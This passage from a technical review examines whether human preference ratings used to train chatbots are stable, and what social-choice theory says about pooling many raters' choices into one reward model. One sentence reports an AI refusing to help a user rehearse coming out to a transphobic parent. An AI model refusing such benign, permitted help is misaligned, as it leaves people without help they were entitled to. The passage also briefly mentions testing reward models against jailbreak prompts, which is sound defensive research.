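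Raters may also hold firm views but understand the question differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their answers, so asking again will not reveal that they read the question differently.

### The same reply, scored twice

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

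The 136 pairs are less alike than this example suggests. The prompts were identical in all but one pair, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the participant scored two different replies and may simply have liked one better. In 44 of the 65, the replies also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so readers cannot calculate a consistency rate for those 44.

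In a robustness check on a far larger pool of PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent, and the rate was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. This pool probably consists largely of different replies to the same message, since PRISM showed people up to four at a time. A person who scores different replies differently is rating them properly.

Repeat ratings may also differ because of PRISM's interface. Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's numbers from participants, so they could not aim for a score they had given before. Participants may also rate the same greeting higher when the other three replies are clumsy than when they are charming. Such a shift need not affect training, which depends only on the order of the replies.

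Some of the 44 pairs may not come from separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM offered two replies from the same model, and these could be identical. One of the pairs answers the message "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which hardly anyone would type in two conversations. The participant probably saw two identical replies side by side and scored them 91 and 50. That would be strange, but it wouldn't be instability over time, and the filters that Ghafouri and colleagues list would not have removed the pair.

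They sorted the 44 pairs by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

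The researchers inferred these causes from the content, without asking the participants. If they could not imagine anyone having a preference about an exchange, they generally called the inconsistency a non-attitude. As one would expect, all 18 greetings and pleasantries ended up in that category. Only four of the 44 pairs concerned contested values, and none was a non-attitude. This is very little support for the paper's claim that ratings fail most where values are at stake.

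A later experiment with some of the same people gives better evidence of instability. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants and had each of them talk to four models side by side. The participants then scored the four conversations on a slider and ranked them. The top-scored model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So in about three trials out of ten, asking about the same conversations in a different way produced a different winner, much as in the gambling experiments. Many of these reversals were probably between models that the participant liked about equally, since the four models' average scores were less than ten points apart.

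### Two wordings of one request

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs. In 240 of 673 observations (36%), one person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points.

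But many of these prompts were supposed to get different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school holds on its pupils. By the definitions in their appendix, the 240 include 106 observations in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

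Their stricter count, which is more useful, contains 78 observations, or 12%. In 47 of these, a rater's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and in the other 31 a rater scored the milder prompt as clearly worse. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The whole panel's average also differed, from 80 for one wording to 65 for the other, and raters who know nothing about reactors could judge only by the wording.

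One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent and found only three pairs. A follow-up survey covered two pairs and had 15 participants. Two of them (about 13%) changed their score by 15 points or more.

### Which raters count as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They do not use the seven pairs to identify these raters. Instead they group the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculate for each rater and theme:

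`inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for random prompts`

The random prompts come from the same rater, and there are as many of them as there are prompts in the theme. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the rater's scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This reading is doubtful, because the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt that mentions children will have a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's, although the second rater is paying closer attention. The same effect could explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score). Ghafouri and colleagues take this correlation as evidence that unstable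 judgements tend to be more permissive.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix. They split the raters at the median, so the filter removes half the panel rather than a few bad raters. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. The consistent half's verdict differed from the whole panel's on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and the inconsistent half's differed on 11 prompts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so any way of halving the panel would flip some verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not compare their result with random halves.

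They also write that filtering shifts the average rating by 13 points, but 13 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the panel's average by only about half as much.

Li and colleagues' own results count against treating the ratings as mostly noise. They found that models predict harm ratings better when fitted to individual raters, and this fitting would not help if individuals had no stable pattern to learn. So the dataset contains lasting differences between people as well as answers that depend on wording.

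### Noise, inattention and the price of asking twice

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that statisticians can already handle noisy raters, for instance by estimating how reliable each one is. They reply that a single noise model would hide practical distinctions, because a developer should discard non-attitudes but respond to constructed preferences by improving the question. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

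They also reply that errors in the same direction will not average out, which is correct in general. If one wording lowers everybody's score by 15 points, adding a thousand raters will only make the wrong average more precise. The reactor pair is a better example of such an error than the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

A few careless raters are unlikely to explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. Careful raters might still read less closely when a reply is as simple as "You're welcome!" The researchers could not predict inconsistency from age, education, politics or other traits, so a developer cannot easily screen for it when hiring raters.

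They respond to the complaint that repeat questions cost too much by suggesting that a developer repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Planned repeats would also settle most of the doubts about their own analysis, which relied on accidental repetitions. They say it is still unknown whether discarding or downweighting inconsistent answers produces a better reward model.

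### What people ask for in their own words

Ratings also leave out people's reasons. PRISM had asked its participants to write two to five sentences instructing an AI how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 answers. A researcher read each one and marked which of about 50 values it requested or rejected. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Fewer than a quarter requested each of the other values, the most common being friendliness and care at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

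Participants who asked for truth wanted different things. Most asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the consensus of experts, with sources, while others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. A few wanted the truth even when it is unpopular, and rejected "political correctness" or censorship. A chatbot that defers to expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and strike others as censored, even though all might tick a box marked "truthful".

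On other matters the participants openly disagreed:

| | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Some participants wanted a virtual friend, and one was content with "false compassion". Others found a human-sounding machine creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Some asked for guardrails against harmful content, while one participant objected that an AI had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. This looks like real disagreement because people volunteered these views and gave reasons, although nobody asked them a second time.

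The exact percentages are less certain. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed particularly over friendliness and customisation. The percentages also depend on how the categories are defined. A plain request to be "helpful" could count as friendliness or usefulness, so a different codebook might well have put a second value above a quarter.

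The answers were also short, averaging 40 words, and they record what came to mind first. Half of the participants did not mention truth, although participants had on average rated factual accuracy as very important on a slider. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale themselves warn that people may leave out whatever they take for granted.

What people ask for can also differ from what they choose. In a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 replies with factual claims, and nine of those replies contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most errors. These participants may have valued truth as much as they claimed but been unable to recognise it, and raters can only reward accuracy they recognise.

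### What a two-way choice leaves out

One participant wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Suppose this person compares a warm, chatty reply to the grieving user with a matter-of-fact one, and picks the matter-of-fact one. The dataset records which reply won, but not that the participant's preference was only a default, which any user may override. Someone who finds human-sounding machines creepy in all circumstances would have produced the same row.

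Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons cannot capture such conditions. That is true of a single comparison but too strong for a whole dataset, because a further comparison, in which the user has asked for a friendly tone, could reveal the exception. But somebody has to think of including that prompt, and the written instruction states the exception outright. (PRISM's question invited participants to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so their answers do not show how often people make such distinctions unprompted.)

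### The same people two years later

The PRISM-X experiment allows a partial test of whether stored preferences go out of date, because its 530 participants had written their instructions in late 2023 and returned in September 2025. Over that period, the share of them who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%.

Kirk and colleagues showed the participants their old instructions, and 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants. This suggests much more stability than Converse found, but he compared separate answers, and it is easier to agree with a statement when a researcher presents it as your own.

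Given the chance, 46.8% of participants edited their text. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, with an average of 121 single-character changes. But the original PRISM answers averaged 40 words, or roughly 240 characters, so the average edit amounted to about half the length of an answer. Some of this may be polishing or added detail. Asking people to write a new instruction before they saw the old one would have been a stricter test.

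The experiment also offers indirect evidence about whether stored ratings stay useful. Kirk and colleagues trained models on the 2023 ratings, and in 2025 the participants scored them four to six points higher than the same model without that training, so the old ratings had evidently kept some of their value. But the trained models also wrote longer replies, which explains a good part of their advantage, and people could easily still prefer longer replies after changing their opinion about, say, guardrails. A direct test would show people the same replies again after some months, without reminding them of their earlier choices, and would include contested subjects.

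### Why asking users does not avoid the problem

PRISM's participants judged replies to their own messages by their own standards, so guessing what a stranger would like cannot explain all the inconsistent scores. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button may also have no opinion.

Fitting a separate model to each user makes random variation a bigger problem, because there are fewer answers to average. If someone picks secular replies 70% of the time, the share measured from 20 comparisons will typically be off by about ten percentage points, compared with about one point for 2,000 comparisons pooled from people with the same tendency. Pooling reduces this random error, but it cannot remove a wording effect that everybody shares.

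A system that repeatedly asks users for their preferences may also record a change in preference when only the type of question has changed, for example from ratings in January to rankings in July. Observing what users do gives different results from asking them. In PRISM-X, behavioural signals, such as which model a participant spoke to first, indicated the same favourite as the participant's stated preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time.

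Some researchers ask people to reflect before they answer, which might settle a constructed preference. Philosophers dispute how much weight an unstable preference deserves. A developer who wants to update a chatbot as its users change their minds first needs to know how often their answers vary even when their views stay the same. Repeating a few questions within days, in the same form, would provide that baseline.

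## Theory: what is lost when many people's choices are pooled

A developer could solve every problem described so far, with raters who represent the users, candidate replies that differ meaningfully, and choices that each rater would repeat a week later. A chatbot trained with one reward model fitted to all those choices can still fail to reflect how many people disagreed and how much they cared. The evidence is mostly mathematical, so its weight depends on how closely the assumptions match a real pipeline.

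### From 60% of raters to 98% of replies

Suppose a user writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Reply x teases the user, and reply y is plain and practical. 60% of raters prefer x and 40% prefer y. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. Nothing is lost at this stage, because anyone can convert 0.405 back into 60%.

The loss comes when the developer trains the chatbot on these scores. The training objective, with its penalty β for drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution:

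`odds of x against y after training = starting odds × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )`

If the starting model gives the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of the joke become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so the trained chatbot gives the joke about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would give the joke 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the plain reply would appear in the solution about once in 640 million conversations, although a real training run would stop long before reaching that point.

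Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. A chatbot that always jokes gives 60% of people the reply they prefer. One that jokes at random 60% of the time gives only 52% the reply they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a developer who wants to please as many people as possible with a single chatbot should have it give the reply the majority prefers, even though the other 40% will almost never get the reply they wanted.

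### When the minority cares more

Majority rule looks worse once preferences differ in strength. Suppose the 60% each gain 3 units of welfare from getting the joke instead of the plain reply, and the 40%, who feel mocked, each lose 10. If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with welfare in place of reward, someone who gains 3 units picks the joke 95% of the time, and someone who loses 10 almost never does.

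`share of choices for x = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.57`

`average change in welfare = 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2`

The joke wins 57% of the comparisons and makes people worse off on average. With β at 0.1, the trained chatbot would tell it about 95% of the time. If the minority lost 100 units each, the joke would still win 57%, because people who almost never pick a reply can hardly pick it less often. (The sum assumes that a unit of welfare is worth the same to everyone. People who reject such comparisons cannot say that the average fell, but they also cannot say that the minority cares more.)

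*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps most customers slightly but badly harms those who needed the money.

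Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that sees only comparisons can always rank the options by average welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that each person picks whichever option they value more, and that nobody records who made which choice. Pooling does rank options by average welfare if people's opinions are spread in the same way around every option's average, and if their opinion of one option is unrelated to their opinion of another. The danger therefore comes from replies like the joke, which divide people much more than the alternatives do. They add that giving extreme preferences more weight can also be dangerous.

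### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two replies, the fitted reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of beating another one on the list. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

This voting rule has some odd properties. Add a third reply to the example, a clumsy version of the plain one, which everybody thinks is worse than the original. The 60% rank the joke first and the clumsy version last. The 40% rank the plain reply first and the joke last. If people always choose according to their rankings, the results are:

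| Reply | Against the joke | Against the plain reply | Against the clumsy version | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain reply | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy version | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain reply now scores highest, although 60% of people still prefer the joke. The developer changed the winner without changing anyone's preferences, by adding a candidate that nobody ranked first. The scores also depend on how often each pair appears, since a reply compared mostly with weak alternatives will win more.

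Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer the clumsy version to the plain reply, the plain reply's count falls to 40% and the joke wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known from research on voting. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to lie, but a user who will keep using the chatbot might.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

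Critics of pooling often cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow required a rule to accept any set of rankings, to produce a complete and consistent order, to respect unanimous preferences, and to order any two options using only people's rankings of those two. He proved that a rule can meet all these requirements only by copying one person's ranking, whatever everyone else thinks. The Borda count violates the last requirement, as the example of the clumsy reply shows.

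*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by asking only for the best reply. But the theorem does not cover choices between two options, where majority voting meets every requirement. It also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If a developer knew how strongly people felt, on a common scale, they could combine people's preferences consistently by adding up their welfare.

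Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that Arrow's conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. She draws a more modest lesson from the theorem, that no way of pooling is neutral between values. That seems right, but it does not show that pooling is impossible. Someone has to decide which of Arrow's requirements to drop, and it may do little harm to drop the requirement that the ranking of two replies depend only on how people rank those two, if the candidate replies are chosen sensibly.

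### How a reward model can overrule everybody

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a linear reward model may fail to respect even unanimous preferences, whereas a model that can give any reply any score does respect them. A linear model describes each reply by a list of numbers, called features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. A reward model is linear if engineers freeze the network that produces the features and fit only the last layer.

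Ge and colleagues test two requirements. *Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers a to b, then a scores higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that the model is able to express, the model reproduces it. Linear models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula can fail both, even when every rater supplies a complete ranking. (The clumsy reply shows that majority consistency can fail without any restriction on the scores, since a majority preferred the joke to each alternative.)

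Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure of unanimity with a single rater and three replies. The rater cares a little about detail and a lot about warmth. Reply a is far more detailed than b and equally warm. Reply c is very slightly less detailed than b and very slightly warmer, so the rater prefers c to b. If the overall size of the weights is limited, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail, because the large gap between a and the other two replies dominates the total error. Reply c then scores below b, even though the only rater prefers c. When several raters disagree, their opposing choices discourage large score gaps, which can have the same effect as an explicit limit.

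The problem persists in more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of fixed width. For linear models, they can guarantee unanimity only when the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Majority consistency can fail even in this idealised case.

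This matters less for pools of human raters, because many people seldom agree unanimously, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. They are more concerned with training on written principles, where the "voters" are a few criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reply that is better on every criterion could still get a lower reward.

Ge and colleagues design a rule that meets both requirements. It considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect unanimous preferences, then fills each place in turn with the eligible reply that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that breaks the requirements less often than Bradley-Terry fitting on both synthetic and real data. Except when people are unanimous, Ge and colleagues' rule treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. It also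 ignores how strongly people feel, so it would still choose the joke that lowers average welfare.

### How much welfare pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the loss of welfare can get. They define a method's distortion as the best average welfare that a permitted chatbot could provide, divided by the average welfare that the method actually provides, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that each reply gives each user a welfare u between 0 and 1, and that a user picks x over y with probability sigmoid(k(u(x) − u(y))). The number k measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the drift penalty.)

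The joke example fits this model with k = 10. Suppose each group gets nothing from the reply it likes less, the joke is worth 0.3 to the 60%, and the plain reply is worth 1 to the 40%. Averaged over everyone, the joke is worth 0.18 and the plain reply 0.40, so always giving the plain reply yields 2.2 times as much welfare as always joking.

Other populations are worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

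`(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)`

This is 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5, and 5.0 when k is 10. The proof uses a small minority that values only one reply, and a large majority that mildly likes every other reply. The two groups are balanced so that every comparison splits 50–50. The minority's reply has the highest average welfare, but the data don't show which reply it is, so a developer can only guess.

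Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Even with no limit on how far the chatbot can drift, its distortion grows at least in proportion to k, and when k is large it is at least about twice the minimum. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. This can happen when the replies that raters compare differ from those the chatbot is likely to give. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between either reply a or reply b and a third reply, c, which the chatbot hardly ever produces. The scores of a and b then mostly reflect how each compares with c, although the chatbot has to choose between a and b. A developer who trains a new model on comparisons of an old model's replies runs a similar risk. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

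An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no reward score. It searches for a chatbot that no other permitted chatbot would beat in a majority of comparisons, and it achieves exactly the minimum distortion. But it would not help in the example, because with only two replies and no drift limit, it too would always tell the joke that wins 57% of the time. All these distortion figures are worst cases over every possible population, so they do not estimate the loss from any actual chatbot.

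### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result about groups. Suppose that each group u has its own linear reward model, and compare its parameters with those of the pooled one. The distance between them is at least:

`ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)`

Here η(u) is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much further its preferences are from a comparison group's than any other group's are, and D is a limit on the size of the features. The bound requires ε to be positive, so it applies only to groups with unusual preferences. From this bound, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum gap between the reward a group gets from the pooled chatbot and what it would get from a chatbot trained for it alone. This minimum gap is larger for small and unusual groups.

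"Impossibility" is a strong word for this. If two groups want different things, no single chatbot can be ideal for both, however the developer trains it. The useful part of the result is that the loss falls more heavily on the smaller group, and a simulation shows how quickly this happens. GPT-4 played users from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers trained one reward model on mixtures of their choices:

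| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At two to one, the model already predicts the minority's choices no better than a coin toss.

The proposed remedy, MaxMin, trains the chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. To find the groups, the algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. In one test, the minority preferred the MaxMin chatbot's answers to the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a chatbot trained on a ten-to-one mixture and 52% for one trained on an even mixture. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so random variation of about seven points either way is normal. In another test,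 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and MaxMin satisfied both groups. But a review can be both positive and short, so the two groups' preferences did not really conflict.

MaxMin ignores how many people are in each group. In the example, it would choose the plain reply, which is also better on average. But it would still choose the plain reply if the joke left 99% of people 3 units better off and the other 1% one unit worse off. MaxMin also requires knowing which group is worst off. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the gaps between one group's scores, not how high they are compared with another group's, so the developer has to choose a common scale. Finding groups also requires a record of who made which choice, which Anthropic's HH dataset lacks.

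### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each reply instead of one score. They tried this on HH, where some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its scores preferred it 13% of the time, though its accuracy at predicting which replies people found helpful fell from 68% to 66%.

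That version succeeded because it was cautious. When the same model used its average scores, it preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time, more often than the standard model did. Caution helps against jailbreaks, but it would also rule out the joke if 95% of people loved it and 5% hated it. The distribution shows that people disagree but doesn't identify who holds which view.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models at once. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the share of models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example, five equally weighted models would meet this condition if three scored the joke higher and two the plain reply. The developer trains a chatbot on each of the five. Each chatbot will almost always give the reply its reward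 model scores higher, but picking one of the five at random for each conversation preserves the 60–40 split.

The set of reward models can be fairly small, for the same reason that an opinion poll can be. If the developer could copy the preferences of 25 people chosen at random, the shares would typically be off by no more than ten percentage points. But nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, each trained to correct the remaining errors.

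This method requires data on how people's choices split on each pair of replies, but not on who made which choice. Several people therefore have to judge the same replies, as they did for some prompts in Community Alignment but for none in HH or PRISM.

Without knowing who made each choice, the developer also cannot tell which preferences go together. Suppose half of all users like jokes and half like religious condolences. These could be the same people or opposite halves of the population, and the shares would be identical. A perfectly calibrated set of chatbots might therefore include one that both jokes and offers religious condolences, even if no user likes both.

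Halpern and colleagues also worry about reward models that represent extreme views, and show how to remove those that disagree with the population far more than the best single model does. But this method treats minority views as extreme. Suppose that 10% of people disagree with the other 90% about everything. A reward model that represents the minority would disagree with a random person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's model. If the developer set the limit at five times the best model's rate, the minority's model would be removed.

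### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

The repairs differ partly because their designers want different things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a chatbot could be pluralistic:

- *Overton pluralism* means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. The chatbot might offer the procrastinating user both a joke and some practical advice.
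- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully answering from a chosen perspective. The user asks for teasing and gets it.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. The chatbot jokes 60% of the time.

A calibrated set of chatbots can serve any of the three, since the developer can show several answers, let the user pick a chatbot, or draw one at random. Drawing at random suits a simulated opinion survey, but it is a strange way to treat an individual, who may get the wrong reply by chance. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to decide which population to match. Steering can satisfy everyone in the example if the chatbot knows what each person wants. However, someone must also decide which perspectives to allow, and a chatbot told to answer as a member of a group may fall back on stereotypes.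 Giving every reasonable answer requires no knowledge of the user, but it makes replies longer, depends on someone's judgement of what is reasonable, and can present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

Limited evidence suggests that people often find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject replies to 107 prompts. Three people judged the three replies to each prompt, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two replies won majority acceptance. The researchers give the date of the country's independence as an example of a question with two valid answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, but the wider federation of Malaysia dates from 1963, so both years are defensible.

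On 79% of prompts, a majority of participants accepted two or more replies. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a hidden consensus that single-winner pooling throws away, but it mostly shows that people accepted replies readily. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting that share at random would have produced two or more majority-accepted replies on about 80% of prompts. The result could even count in favour of pooling, since losing the second reply matters little if most people were happy with the first. A forced choice between two replies cannot show whether the rejected one was nearly as good or unacceptable.

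### Users instead of raters

These results hold whether a developer pools the choices of users or of paid annotators: 60% still becomes 98%, a majority with a mild preference can still outvote a minority with much more at stake, and the scores still follow a Borda count. Consulting users changes who is in the majority, which may be an improvement. But in the Pell Grant example, the feedback already comes from the company's own customers, including the low-income students.

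Asking users continually does not help either, as long as the developer pools the answers. Most of these proofs already assume unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind only make the same result more precise. Continual asking may also create new problems, because people who use a chatbot all day will supply more choices than people who use it once a month, and so will have more influence on the reward model.

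It helps more to collect many choices from each person and keep them together. When each user makes one comparison, the minimum distortion found by Gölz and colleagues applies to any method. When each user makes several, it applies only to methods with a certain voting property, including RLHF and Nash learning, so a method without that property might do better. Enough repeated choices would in principle reveal how strongly a person feels, but this could take a very long time. By the logistic formula, someone who loses 10 units from the joke would pick it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and someone who loses 5 would pick it about once in 150, so the two would probably look the same after a few dozen comparisons.

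### A separate model for each person

If each person has a separate model, the developer doesn't have to combine different people's preferences, so Arrow's theorem and the minimum gap between groups no longer apply. Strength of feeling also matters less, because the developer can give the 40% the plain reply knowing only that they prefer it, not whether the joke makes them worse off by 1 unit or 100.

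Some of the mathematics applies even to one person's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their Borda result for any hidden influence on the choices, including the day of the week or the rater's mood. If someone enjoys teasing on most days but hates it on bad ones, a personal reward model that has no data on the kind of day will pool that person's days just as a shared model pools people. Hollender and Kraiczy's example of the overruled rater also involves only one person.

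*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a middle course between one model for everyone and one for each person, in which the chatbot treats people differently according to what their accounts reveal, such as their settings or custom instructions. If half the users want only x, the other half want only y, and their accounts reveal which they want, average welfare doubles from one half to one. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply that the chatbot is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, even with a single comparison per user. If accounts reveal nothing about what people want, the earlier minimum on distortion still applies in full.

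Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The improvement depends on grouping people who want similar things. Demographic differences were mostly modest in PRISM and in Ali and colleagues' work, so age or gender alone would probably do little to help predict which reply a person wants. An explicit instruction such as "be blunt with me" should help more.

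Even with personal models, people must make some decisions together. A developer has to choose a default for new users before it knows anything about them, and set limits that apply to everyone, partly because one person's chatbot can affect other people. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small because they fear that full personalisation would create echo chambers and reinforce existing biases. If the developer bases these shared decisions on people's preferences, it has to pool those preferences again, and a majority that cares only slightly can outvote a minority with a great deal to lose.

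## Experiments that ask each user about their own values

A separate model for each person avoids pooling, but it has to learn that person's preferences, most directly through an interview. A language model questions the user and stores the answers as text or numbers. The system then uses them to predict which replies the user would like, or to write those replies. For example, asking the procrastinating user a question or two about being teased might settle whether to offer the joke. Researchers have tried this approach with several hundred people, though mostly on subjects much narrower than a chatbot's general behavior.

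### A five-minute interview

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and called it generative active task elicitation (GATE). The researchers gave GPT-4 a subject and had it write each question based on the participant's earlier answers. After five minutes, GPT-4 received the transcript and some new cases, and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each. The participant judged the same cases independently.

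The three subjects were which online articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each of the 388 participants was assigned one subject and one method. GPT-4 interviewed some of them by inventing cases for them to judge, some with yes-or-no questions, and some with open-ended questions. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences without an interview, much as ChatGPT users do when they fill in the custom instructions that accompany later prompts. For the subject of online articles, two more groups labelled existing articles.

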